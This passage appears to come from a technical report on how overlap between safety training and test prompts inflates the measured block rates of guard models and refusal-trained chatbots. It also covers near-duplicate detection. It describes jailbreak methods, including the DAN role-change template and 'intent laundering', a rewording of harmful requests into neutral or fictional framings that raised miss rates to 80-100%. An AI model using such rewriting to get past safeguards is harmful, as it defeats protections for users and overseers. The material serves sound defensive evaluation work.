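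Even if the explanation is right, it may not apply to safety training. The paper that introduced the scenario described GPT-4 trading on the tip and then hiding it, so a model trained on web text about the prompt could have learned to imitate the failure. Refusal training would have paired the prompt with a refusal instead. The result is a reason to check whether s ≥ u when prompts may have leaked through web text, but little reason to expect a test full of refusal-training prompts to understate a safeguard's performance.

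### Memorised prompts

A cleaner way to study exposure is to leak test items into a model's training data on purpose and compare it with a model that never saw them. Evertz, Risse and colleagues did this in *Chasing Shadows* (2025) for software vulnerability detection, where a model judges whether a piece of code has a security flaw. They split each of three public datasets into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, on the training part. They then fine-tuned five more models per dataset, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test set to the training data.

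F1 rose almost linearly with the share leaked, and a 20% leak added 0.08 to 0.11. The mixture formula, B = u + c·(s − u), predicts that a block rate changes linearly with c if s and u stay fixed. The formula applies only roughly to F1, which is not a simple average over test items, but the slope corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 to 0.55 between seen and new items.

The direction of the effect should carry over to safety data more reliably than its size. Evertz and colleagues trained for ten passes over exact copies of test items with their labels, which is heavy exposure. Safeguards may also have less room for inflation, because the gap cannot exceed 1 − u. A guard that already blocks 95% of new attacks can gain at most five percentage points from overlap. The researchers describe their case studies as "illustrative lower bounds", but their experiment does not show that the figure is a lower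 bound for refusals or guard models.

The team also tested seven commercial and open models for accidental leakage by giving them the first halves of commit messages (programmers' short descriptions of their code changes) and functions from one of the datasets. None of the models could complete any of them. The laboratory leak therefore shows the effect overlap can have, but not that it was present in those seven models.

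*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment with mathematics and science questions. The researchers fine-tuned one model on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks, and another on 15,000 clean examples. The contaminated model scored 10.8 points higher on average. The gain ranged from 18 points on one mathematics competition to zero on another, so even repeated training on the exact test items did not always raise the score.

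Memorisation also extends beyond exact wording. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 100 leaked GSM8K problems each and left out another 100 as a control. They repeated the training four times per model. Compared with the control problems, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases. They estimate that 76% of the effect carried over to the paraphrases (95% interval 50% to 113%).

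The task was arithmetic and the rewrites kept the numbers and the answer, so the figure may not hold for attack prompts. But if something similar happens in safety training, a developer who counts only exact copies will set c too low, which makes the lower bound on u too high. Suppose the 60% overlap in the example consists of 20% exact copies and 40% near-duplicates. Counting only the exact copies gives a lower bound of (0.868 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.835, well above the true rate of 0.70.

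The block rate on seen attacks can also change over time. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions with their answers at different points in a model's pretraining. The effect on benchmark scores grew with the number of repetitions and could fade as training continued. Similarly, a safeguard that blocks 98% of seen attacks just after safety training may block fewer after the developer trains the model on other data.

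### Surface cues

A model can also block more of the overlapping prompts without having memorized any of them. If harmful training prompts share a feature that harmless ones lack, such as a stock opening, the model can learn to block prompts with that feature instead of prompts that are harmful. This shortcut works on test prompts from the same source but fails on new attacks that lack the feature, so it raises s and has little effect on u.

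Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, shows how easily a guard picks up such cues. The experiment used 647 harmful requests, each in indirect, direct and blunt versions. Karne fine-tuned the guard model Qwen3Guard on 450 of them with different sets of harmless prompts, each time setting the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary user prompts.

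Training on the harmful requests in their original wording led the guard to flag prompts for containing certain words. The share of harmless XSTest prompts it flagged rose from 0.4% to about 14%, and many of those prompts contain words like "kill". Training on all three versions led it to flag prompts for being worded indirectly. It caught 98% of the held-out indirect requests that the chatbot would have answered, up from 24%, but it also flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. When Karne added harmless prompts in all three styles to the training data, the guard flagged only 1.1% of the harmless indirect prompts and still caught 89% of the harmful requests.

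Harmless training data can also create shortcuts, which Karne says happens when a style appears under only one label. Karne added prompts from OR-Bench, a public set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to the training set with the original wording. The guard then caught only 4% of the held-out indirect requests, far fewer than before any fine-tuning. It had apparently learned that indirect requests on sensitive subjects were safe.

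These results make a high block rate harder to interpret. The guard that caught 98% would have looked excellent on a test with harmful indirect prompts and ordinary harmless ones. It had also learned something more general, since its average block rate on 24 outside benchmarks rose from 44% to 64%. But that 20-point gain was much smaller than its 74-point gain on prompts from the same rewriting process. The two tests differ in difficulty and in their distance from the training data, so the difference between the gains is only a rough indication of how much the shared style helped.

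Other researchers have found similar shortcuts elsewhere in safety training:

- Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that refusals to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix always carry the label "unharmful". Adding a refusal sentence to a harmful response could make a guard pass it.
- *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes chatbots that learn to refuse because of wording in the harmful training prompts, including terms such as "inject" and "drop" that are ordinary in database programming.
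- *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that AI agents trained to resist attacks can learn keywords that correlate with the attack label without learning what makes something a threat.

A classifier may even learn to recognise the dataset a prompt came from. Removing repeated prompts does little to remove these cues, because prompts with no sentences in common can still have the same style.

### Near-duplicates within the test

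Near-duplicates within the test set also make the block rate less precise than the number of prompts suggests, though the rate may still be right on average. Forty variants of the plum jam prompt are much less informative than 40 unrelated attacks, because a safeguard that blocks one variant will probably block most of the others.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Suppose a template has m variants, and the results on any two of them have correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 the results are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the safeguard blocks either all the variants or none. If each result has variance σ², the variance of their average is

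(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the prompts were independent, the variance would be σ²/m, so clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ and the margin of error by the square root of that factor. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the same factor.

A test of 1,000 prompts from 50 templates, with 20 variants of each and a within-template correlation of ρ = 0.5, has a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. It is therefore about as precise as a test of 95 independent prompts. Near a block rate of 87%, its 95% margin of error is about 7 points, compared with about 2 points for 1,000 independent prompts. Adding templates would reduce the margin much more than adding variants, because doubling the test to 2,000 prompts from the same templates raises the effective number only from 95 to 98, and no number of variants can raise it above 100.

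The value of ρ matters a great deal, and 0.5 is an assumption. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions in a general knowledge test into 14 broad subjects and found a median correlation of 0.001 in the differences between pairs of models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same item repeatedly and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. Close variants of one attack are probably more like repeated ratings than like questions on one subject, but a developer can estimate ρ from its own test results.

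Even a low correlation can matter if the groups are large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same correction to safety tests and calculates that with 25 prompts per group and ρ = 0.1, a test's effective sample size is only about 29% of its nominal size. Kaur also warns against counting repeated responses as separate trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports a test with 328 held-out prompts and five responses to each, which gives far fewer than 1,640 independent results.

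Papers disagree on the best way to compute the margin. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the observed correlation within each group. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that such methods are unreliable on small tests. Of the several methods it compared, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage across sample sizes. The 7-point margin is based on about 95 effective prompts, so it is best treated as approximate.

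Margins like these don't account for overlap with the training data. In the first example, a test of 1,000 independent prompts would give a range of about 85% to 89%, and the wider margin would give 80% to 94%. Neither range includes the true block rate on new attacks, which is 70%. Adding more prompts with the same mix of seen and new attacks would only narrow the range around 87%.

### Stacked safeguards

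Overlap can cause larger errors when a developer combines several safeguards. For example, a guard model may screen prompts before they reach a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests, so an attack has to get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation, in which the chance that both layers miss an attack is the product of their miss rates if they fail independently.

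Suppose the guard misses 2% of the test attacks and the chatbot misses 5%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 0.1% of attacks get past both layers. If both tests overlap heavily with the training data, the miss rates on new attacks might be 30% and 40%. Then 12% of new attacks get past both layers, even if the layers fail independently. The first miss rate was too low by a factor of 15 and the second by a factor of eight, so their product is too low by a factor of 120.

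Independence is itself a generous assumption. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, where ρ is now the correlation between their misses on the same prompts:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two safeguard layers have miss rates of 30% and 40%, a correlation of 0.3 between their misses raises the joint miss rate from 12% to about 19%. Correlations like this are likely when developers build both layers from the same red-team log. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered safeguards, warns that layers with shared training data, base models or policy categories "fail together". Some correlation seems to occur even when no attacker is looking for common weaknesses. Karne tested 21 pairs of monitors on reworded requests, and in 15 pairs both monitors missed the same request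 more often than they would if their misses were independent.

The mixture of seen and new attacks is enough to produce such a correlation. Suppose 10% of real attacks are new to both layers, the guard misses 2% of seen attacks and 30% of new ones, the chatbot misses 5% and 40%, and the layers fail independently within each group. Across all attacks, the guard misses 4.8% and the chatbot misses 8.5%. Multiplying these two rates gives 0.4% as the share of attacks that get past both layers. The correct figure is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 12%, or about 1.3%, which is three times as high. The 10% of attacks that are new account for 93% of those that get past both layers.

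## Comparing results on familiar and newly written attacks

The size of the inflation depends on the seen-new gap, s − u. Outsiders rarely have the training data needed to calculate this gap, so they instead test the safeguard on well-known public prompts and on prompts they have just written, then subtract the second score from the first. If the safeguard does much worse on the new prompts, they may conclude that its developer trained it on the public ones.

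The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The public prompts, or prompts much like them, were in the training data.
2. The new prompts had no counterparts there.
3. Both groups would be equally hard for a safeguard that had trained on neither.
4. Both groups have the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts.
5. So the difference between the two scores measures the effect of overlap.

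The mix of harmful and harmless prompts matters a great deal when testers compare accuracy, the share of all prompts that a guard labels correctly, but not when they compare block rates, which count only harmful prompts.

### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. About half of the new prompts were disguised as research questions or business requests. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that training on public benchmarks may explain such gaps, and argues that buyers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise.

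The paper's dataset table contains a mistake relevant to this result. Its rows add up to 1,545 prompts rather than 1,445, because the harmless column sums to 610 but its printed total is 510. The published results match the smaller total. For example, LlamaGuard-3-8B labelled 97.3% of harmless prompts and 21.8% of harmful prompts correctly, which gives its reported overall accuracy of 48.4% only if there were 510 harmless prompts.

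The new group had 135 harmful prompts and ten harmless ones, which leaves 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in the public group. The paper describes the public group as coming from three jailbreak datasets, but those are too small to supply 1,300 prompts. The group must also include harmless chats from OpenAssistant, a public collection.

So 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guard that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public group and 7% on the new group, a gap of about 32 points that has nothing to do with its training data. More generally, if h is the harmful share of a test, B the block rate and p the share of harmless prompts that the guard lets through, then

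accuracy = h·B + (1 − h)·p

If B and p are the same in both groups, the difference in mix alone produces a gap of (0.931 − 0.615) × (p − B), or about 0.316 × (p − B). This makes up 24 of the 26.2 points reported for LlamaGuard-3-8B, but only three of the 57.2 points reported for Qwen3Guard-8B.

Young does not report separate block rates for the two groups, but the published percentages limit them to narrow ranges. The exact rates can't be calculated without knowing how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard labelled correctly.

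| Guard model | Reported gap in accuracy (points) | Block rate, public attacks | Block rate, new attacks | Gap in block rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% | 53 to 62 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% | 18 to 27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% | 0 to 9 |
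| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% | −6 to 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% | 3 to 12 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% | −4 to 5 |

The table leaves out WildGuard because the model's published figures are inconsistent. No whole number of correct answers out of 145 gives the reported 41.5%. The table also leaves out a community version of LlamaGuard, for which the paper lists no gap.

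When harmless prompts are excluded, LlamaGuard-3-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may have no gap, while Qwen3Guard's remains very large. A small gap is a poor reason to choose a guard, however. LlamaGuard-3-8B's block rate has little room to fall on new attacks because it misses nearly four in five public ones. The block rate on new attacks and the false alarm rate are together a better guide. Young suggests Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or LlamaGuard-3-1B for settings where new attacks are likely, but Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B blocks about as many new attacks as either and flags 12% of harmless prompts, while the other two each flag more than a third.

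#### What could explain Qwen3Guard's gap

Overlap is one possible explanation, but Young did not inspect any training data. Feng and colleagues list the training data of both Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 as undisclosed. At least one of Young's new prompts also used a template that had been public for years, in which the user tells the model that it is now DAN.

The new prompts were also harder. Young describes the public prompts as openly harmful and easy to match to a pattern, and the new ones as requests with a plausible professional context. Across all the guards, error rates were between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench requests and 97% on the business prompts. Some public prompts were hard too. The guards misclassified 57% of the public jailbreaks collected from real users.

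Some of the labels are debatable too. One example is a customer who asks for a late refund because of a death in the family, and another is a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. Judging by the error rates, most prompts of both kinds are labelled "refuse". Young reports high agreement between annotators, but a guard will let the refund request through if its developer never meant it to enforce a shop's returns policy. That lowers its score on the new group for reasons unrelated to its training prompts.

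Qwen3Guard beats Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B by about eight points on public attacks but labels only 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, compared with Granite's 68. Harder prompts should lower both guards' scores, but there is no obvious reason they would reverse the order. Overlap with training data could reverse it, and so could a difference in what Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) and IBM (Granite) count as harmful. Young acknowledges that the gaps may come from a change in the kind of prompt or from overfitting to a style, and that the experiment cannot prove contamination. The estimates are also fairly imprecise because there are few new prompts and many share a framing.

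Gaps of this size also occur between public datasets. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) found that a smaller Qwen guard flagged all 103 HarmBench prompts tested but only 55% of 154 prompts from StrongREJECT, another public list of harmful requests. WildGuard flagged every prompt in both. If StrongREJECT had been private, the Qwen guard's 45-point drop would have looked like strong evidence that it had trained on HarmBench. It may have, but the drop could also come from where the guard sets the boundary between safe and unsafe.

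### Rewriting the same requests

Testers can keep the requests constant by rewriting familiar prompts instead of inventing new ones. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) applies this method to AdvBench and HarmBench. Golchin and Wetter argue that both lists overuse "triggering cues", phrases so openly sinister that real attackers would rarely choose them. They had a language model replace these cues with neutral wording and move real people and institutions into invented settings, while preserving the intent and the practical details.

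Ten chatbots received the original and rewritten requests, and a language model judged their replies. A rewritten request counted as a miss only if the reply was both unsafe and usable in the real world. With rewriting, the average miss rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. On StrongREJECT, which was not used to design the method, it rose from 3.5% to 88.1%.

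This is good evidence that the chatbots' refusals depended heavily on wording. Because every rewritten request has an original with the same intent, a change in topics or in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts cannot explain the result. But this dependence could arise without any overlap between the training data and these lists. A chatbot could learn to refuse requests with alarming words by training on any collection of blunt harmful requests, even if its developer had removed AdvBench and everything like it.

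The rewriting also makes the requests harder to recognise as harmful, so a chatbot that had never seen either version would probably still refuse the blunt one more often. Fictional settings are an old jailbreak tactic, and Golchin and Wetter turn their method into a jailbreak by letting the rewriter try again after each failure. This raised the success rate to 90–100% on every chatbot they tested. Because a method based on public data worked on chatbots from many developers, Golchin and Wetter infer that developers' private tests and safety training probably depend on similar cues. That is plausible, but they did not examine the private data.

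Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing new requests in the same blunt style as AdvBench and comparing how often chatbots refuse each set. If the chatbots respond only to cues, they should refuse both sets equally often. If training on AdvBench itself matters, they should refuse its requests more often than the new ones.

Rewriting experiments also need a control for the rewriting itself. When Feng and colleagues inserted refusal phrases into harmful responses, they also inserted three neutral phrases to test whether any added text would change the guard's classification. A similar control for intent laundering would move a request into an invented setting but keep the alarming words. If the miss rate rose almost as much as it does with full intent laundering, the setting would matter more than the removal of the alarming words.

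#### Repetition within AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter also measured how similar the requests within each dataset are to one another. They converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the similarity of every pair. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-duplicate in the dataset. At 0.85, about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K mathematics problems. HarmBench was less repetitive. At 0.85, 16% of its requests had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% in a GSM8K sample of the same size.

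Part of this similarity comes from stock openings that many requests share, so the percentages depend on the embedding model as well as the threshold. For their main experiment, Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-duplicates, using a similarity threshold of 0.9, which reduced AdvBench to 207 requests.

Repeated requests in a test make its score less precise, but they do not by themselves show that a model was trained on the test. However, if a developer split AdvBench at random into training and test sets, many of the test requests would have near-duplicates in the training data.

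### Writing a matched test

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by making the new prompts as similar to the old ones as possible in everything except exposure. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They showed human writers three GSM8K problems at a time and asked for new problems with the same number of steps. They did not use language models to write any of the problems, and they discarded some so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

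They then checked the match in several ways. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another group, given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, solved an average of 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets. This last check is the most relevant, because problems that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models.

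Because the two sets of problems match, a drop in accuracy on the new set is much easier to interpret. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, including nearly every version in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so even a model with an inflated score had learned something that carried over to new problems.

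Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the drop came from memorised test questions. They measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K's test set and compared this with the size of its drop. The rank correlation was 0.36, which suggests that memorisation explains only part of the effect. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but was not especially likely to generate the questions. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their public training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it.

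The gap on a matched test therefore measures more than the effect of copied questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as an estimate of "the combined effect of public exposure", and recommends pairing each public task with its own counterpart where possible. A safety team that found such a gap would know that the public score was inflated, but would have to check its own records to find out why.

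#### A matched test for a safety benchmark

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, applied the same idea to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They chose it partly for its relevance to safety. They wrote new questions without help from language models, and the new set had to pass four tests. Older models had to score about the same on both sets, a classifier and human volunteers had to be unable to tell the sets apart, and the questions in both had to have similar embeddings. They then compared 20 models on the two sets. Some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions, and GPT-4 scored 11 points higher.

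Passing these tests does not prove that the two sets are equally hard. The scores of one older model, Davinci-002, differed by 3.3 points between the sets, with a margin of error of eight points, so the test could have missed a real difference of several points. Older models are also weak, and if a model gets few questions right on either set, its scores are little help in comparing their difficulty. Haimes and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by giving the older models worked examples and letting them choose more than one answer.

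They also had to leave out part of TruthfulQA. Its creators chose many of the questions because one version of GPT-3 got them wrong, and that version is no longer available to filter new questions. Being unable to repeat the filter is a serious obstacle for jailbreak tests such as WildJailbreak's, which contain only attacks that have already worked on some model. If researchers wrote new attacks in the same style without filtering them, the new set would be easier, and they could conclude that there was no overlap when there was a lot.

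#### Building the match in from the start

Creating matched sets is easier before a benchmark is published, because nobody has to write new prompts that imitate old ones. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, has a practice set and a confidential official set of 12,000 prompts each, drawn at random from one pool. Random selection makes the two sets similar in difficulty and mix of prompts, apart from chance differences. If a chatbot does much better on the practice set, exposure to those prompts is a likely reason.

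But a match this close also hides some kinds of overlap. If a developer hires the same prompt writers and trains on thousands of their other prompts, its chatbot may do equally well on the practice and official sets but badly on attacks written by anyone else. A matched test can detect exposure to particular prompts, but not familiarity with their writers, which raises both scores. Young's new prompts are better at revealing that kind of weakness, although they cannot show its cause.

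*GIM* (2026), a general reasoning benchmark, tested 47 model configurations on 615 public and 205 private problems before releasing the public ones, and found little gap between the two sets. The ability estimates from each set had a correlation of about 0.97, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. Because models could not yet have been exposed to the public problems, any gap at this stage must come from the problems themselves. Developers can subtract it from the gap they measure after release.

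The two estimates for each model were about equal, which rules out a general rise in scores on the public problems. The high correlation alone would not rule this out, because it could be nearly perfect even if every model gained ten points on those problems.

### Changing the model instead of the prompts

Another approach is to keep the prompts the same and compare two models, only one of which has seen them. If F and N are a safeguard's block rates on familiar and new attacks, and F₀ and N₀ are the block rates of a reference safeguard that trained on neither, then

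estimated effect of overlap = (F − N) − (F₀ − N₀)

Suppose a guard blocks 95% of familiar attacks and 60% of new ones, while the reference guard blocks 75% and 50%. The gap is 35 points for the first guard and 25 points for the reference guard, which had no exposure to the familiar attacks. The estimated effect of overlap is the difference between these gaps, 10 points. This estimate assumes that the difference in difficulty between familiar and new attacks changes both guards' block rates by the same number of points, which is doubtful when either rate is close to 0% or 100%.

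The older models in the GSM1k and TruthfulQA studies are rough references of this kind. The ideal reference for a guard is the same guard trained without the familiar prompts, which usually only the developer can make. Experiments that leave one dataset out of training create such a reference by removing all the prompts from one source.

Researchers can also start with a clean model and train a copy of it on the test data, as in the vulnerability-detection experiment described earlier. A model trained on leaked test data can outscore one trained on a much larger clean dataset. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, the contaminated model scored 44.5% on one mathematics test, while a model trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 37.5%.

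In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested whether comparing scores on public and private cases would detect leakage in their benchmark, which measures potentially harmful errors in medical advice. They deliberately leaked the public cases to two models, putting them in one model's prompt and fine-tuning the other on them. Both models became nearly perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main study showed this pattern, and their scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.95.

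This check is useful because without it, finding no gap could just mean that the comparison was too insensitive to detect one. But Wu and colleagues tested it against extreme exposure. If a developer's training data contained a few of the cases, or paraphrases of them, the gap might be too small to notice. Leaking 5%, 10% and 20% of the public cases into the training data would show how small an effect the comparison can detect. The benchmark also concerns bad advice given in good faith, so the result provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

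#### Using dates

An easier way to find unseen attacks is to select prompts by date, since a safeguard cannot have trained on prompts written after its training. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts collected from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data was tested on the rest, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

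The true miss rate on new jailbreaks was probably higher than 5.5%, because that figure is an average over the later months, which contain both seen and new templates. Part of the dataset samples each day's jailbreaks by their popularity on a website at the time, so old jailbreaks that stay popular can reappear months later with a different request.

Later attacks may also differ in difficulty, because attackers adapt as developers improve their defences. Dating the prompts cannot separate the effect of newness from that of a change in tactics. Piet and colleagues also retrained a detector every week on its own predictions, without new human labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this lowered the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. The later jailbreaks were evidently not too hard for this kind of detector once it had trained on recent examples, so much of the original detector's decline probably came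 from lack of exposure.

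## Finding and removing near-duplicates

A developer has to compare its test with its training data to measure how much of the test overlaps. A test of 1,000 prompts and a training set of 50,000 form 50 million pairs, too many for people to read, so developers use programs to check whether two prompts count as the same. Some programs compare text and others compare meaning.

### Comparing text

The check that takes the least compute looks for prompts that are identical after normalisation, which removes differences that don't matter. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on an open training dataset, describes standardising variant forms of each character, converting everything to lower case and dropping common words such as "the". The program stores a short fingerprint of every normalised training prompt and looks up each test prompt among them, so the work grows with the number of prompts, not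 the number of pairs. Nearly every match is a real duplicate, but one changed word is enough to prevent a match. Normalisation also misses some character differences. For example, the standard conversion turns full-width letters into ordinary ones but doesn't change the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a".

N-gram matching tolerates small changes. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the word pieces that language models process), and the program measures how much of a test prompt also appears in the training data in runs of that length. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a paper on searching very large text collections, uses strings of 50 characters instead of words:

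η = (number of the item's strings found in the training data) / (number of strings in the item)

The paper labels an item clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between.

Using an index takes less computation than comparing every training example with every test item. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the developers indexed every 8-gram in the test items, then looked up the training data's 8-grams in that index.

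N-gram matching misses a lot of rewording. If someone replaces every eighth word of a 200-word prompt, no run of eight words survives, so the 8-gram score is zero even though 175 words are unchanged. N-gram matching can also falsely match unrelated items that share stock text. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two algebra questions that have the same four answer options but are about different statements. A larger n reduces false matches but misses more real ones, and developers haven't settled on a value. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine model releases and found n-gram lengths from 10 to 20, and every method the developers named compared text rather than meaning.

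Jaccard similarity ignores word order. If A and B are the sets of words in two prompts, it is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If all its words are distinct, the prompt with every eighth word replaced has a similarity of 175/225, or 0.78, to the original.

Calculating J for every pair takes too long on a large dataset, so programs estimate it with MinHash. A hash function assigns each word a fixed, random-looking number, and the program records the lowest number in each prompt. Each word in A ∪ B is equally likely to have the lowest number overall, and the two prompts' minimums match only if the word with that number is in both, so they match with probability J. If the program repeats this with 128 different hash functions, the share of matching minimums estimates J with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/128),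 or about 0.03 at J = 0.9.

The program can then split the 128 numbers into, say, 16 bands of eight and compare only prompts that match on all eight numbers in at least one band. The probability that it compares a pair with similarity J is 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶, which is nearly 100% for a similarity of 0.9 but only 6% for 0.5.

### Why one threshold is not enough

These measures work badly on attack prompts because most of the text is often template. Take a harmless request of 10 words, such as one for the plum jam recipe, inside a template of 190 words, and suppose all the words are distinct. A prompt with the same template and a different 10-word request shares 190 of 210 words with it:

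J = 190/210 ≈ 0.90

A prompt with the same request in a different 190-word template shares only 10 of 390:

J = 10/390 ≈ 0.03

At a threshold of 0.8, the program flags prompts that share a template but misses prompts that share a request. A threshold low enough to catch the shared request would also flag any two long prompts that have ten ordinary words in common. With the MinHash bands above, the program has about a three in a trillion chance of comparing the two prompts with the same request at all. Counting 8-grams instead of words lowers their similarity further. If the request comes at the end, the prompts share three 8-grams out of 383, a similarity below 0.01.

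The developer therefore needs to compare templates and requests separately. If it generated the prompts itself, it should already know which template and request went into each. For prompts collected from users, a program can look for long passages that recur across many prompts, or a language model can extract the request, as GPT-4 did for WildTeaming. *MixtureVitae* describes filtering out exam instructions and other boilerplate before matching, and a developer could filter out known attack templates the same way.

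Developers can also partly fix this with little effort by adding the bare requests to the list of test items. Many n-gram tools measure how much of the test item appears in a training prompt. A training prompt that puts the same 10-word request in another template covers only 5% of a full 200-word attack, but all of the bare request. This works only for requests copied nearly word for word, because changing three words of a 10-word request lowers the Jaccard similarity to 7/13, or 0.54.

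### Comparing meaning

To recognise a reworded request, a program can convert each prompt into an embedding, as Golchin and Wetter did to find repeated requests within AdvBench and HarmBench. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The program runs the embedding model once per prompt, and comparing the resulting lists of numbers takes little compute. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end graphics processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text, but a safety training set is usually a tiny fraction of that size.

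Choosing a similarity threshold is difficult. Yang and colleagues found that 0.8 might suit questions about abstract algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would produce many false matches in algebra. Harmful requests on the same subject may also produce false matches, because their embeddings can be similar even when the requests differ. In the data that Spiesberger and colleagues studied, 60–85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates, so a filter set at 0.8 would have removed many items that were not duplicates. It would also have missed duplicates with lower scores.

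Yang and colleagues developed a method called the "LLM decontaminator". For each test item, a program finds the k training items with the most similar embeddings, and GPT-4 makes the final decision on whether each is a rewording of the test item. With 1,000 test prompts, 50,000 training items and k = 5, GPT-4 checks 5,000 pairs instead of all 50 million, and the number it checks doesn't grow with the training set.

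The evaluation used questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, that a language model had reworded in English or translated into Chinese. For each of three subjects, each method had to distinguish 100 rewritten pairs from 100 random ones. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 across the subjects.

| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 |
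| Embeddings, model not multilingual | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The comparison is biased against n-gram matching and in favour of the judge. The rewording program retried whenever a check such as n-gram overlap still recognised the result, so n-gram matching was almost bound to fail. The judge was also tested on random pairs, which are easy to tell apart, whereas in real use it sees only the pairs with the most similar embeddings.

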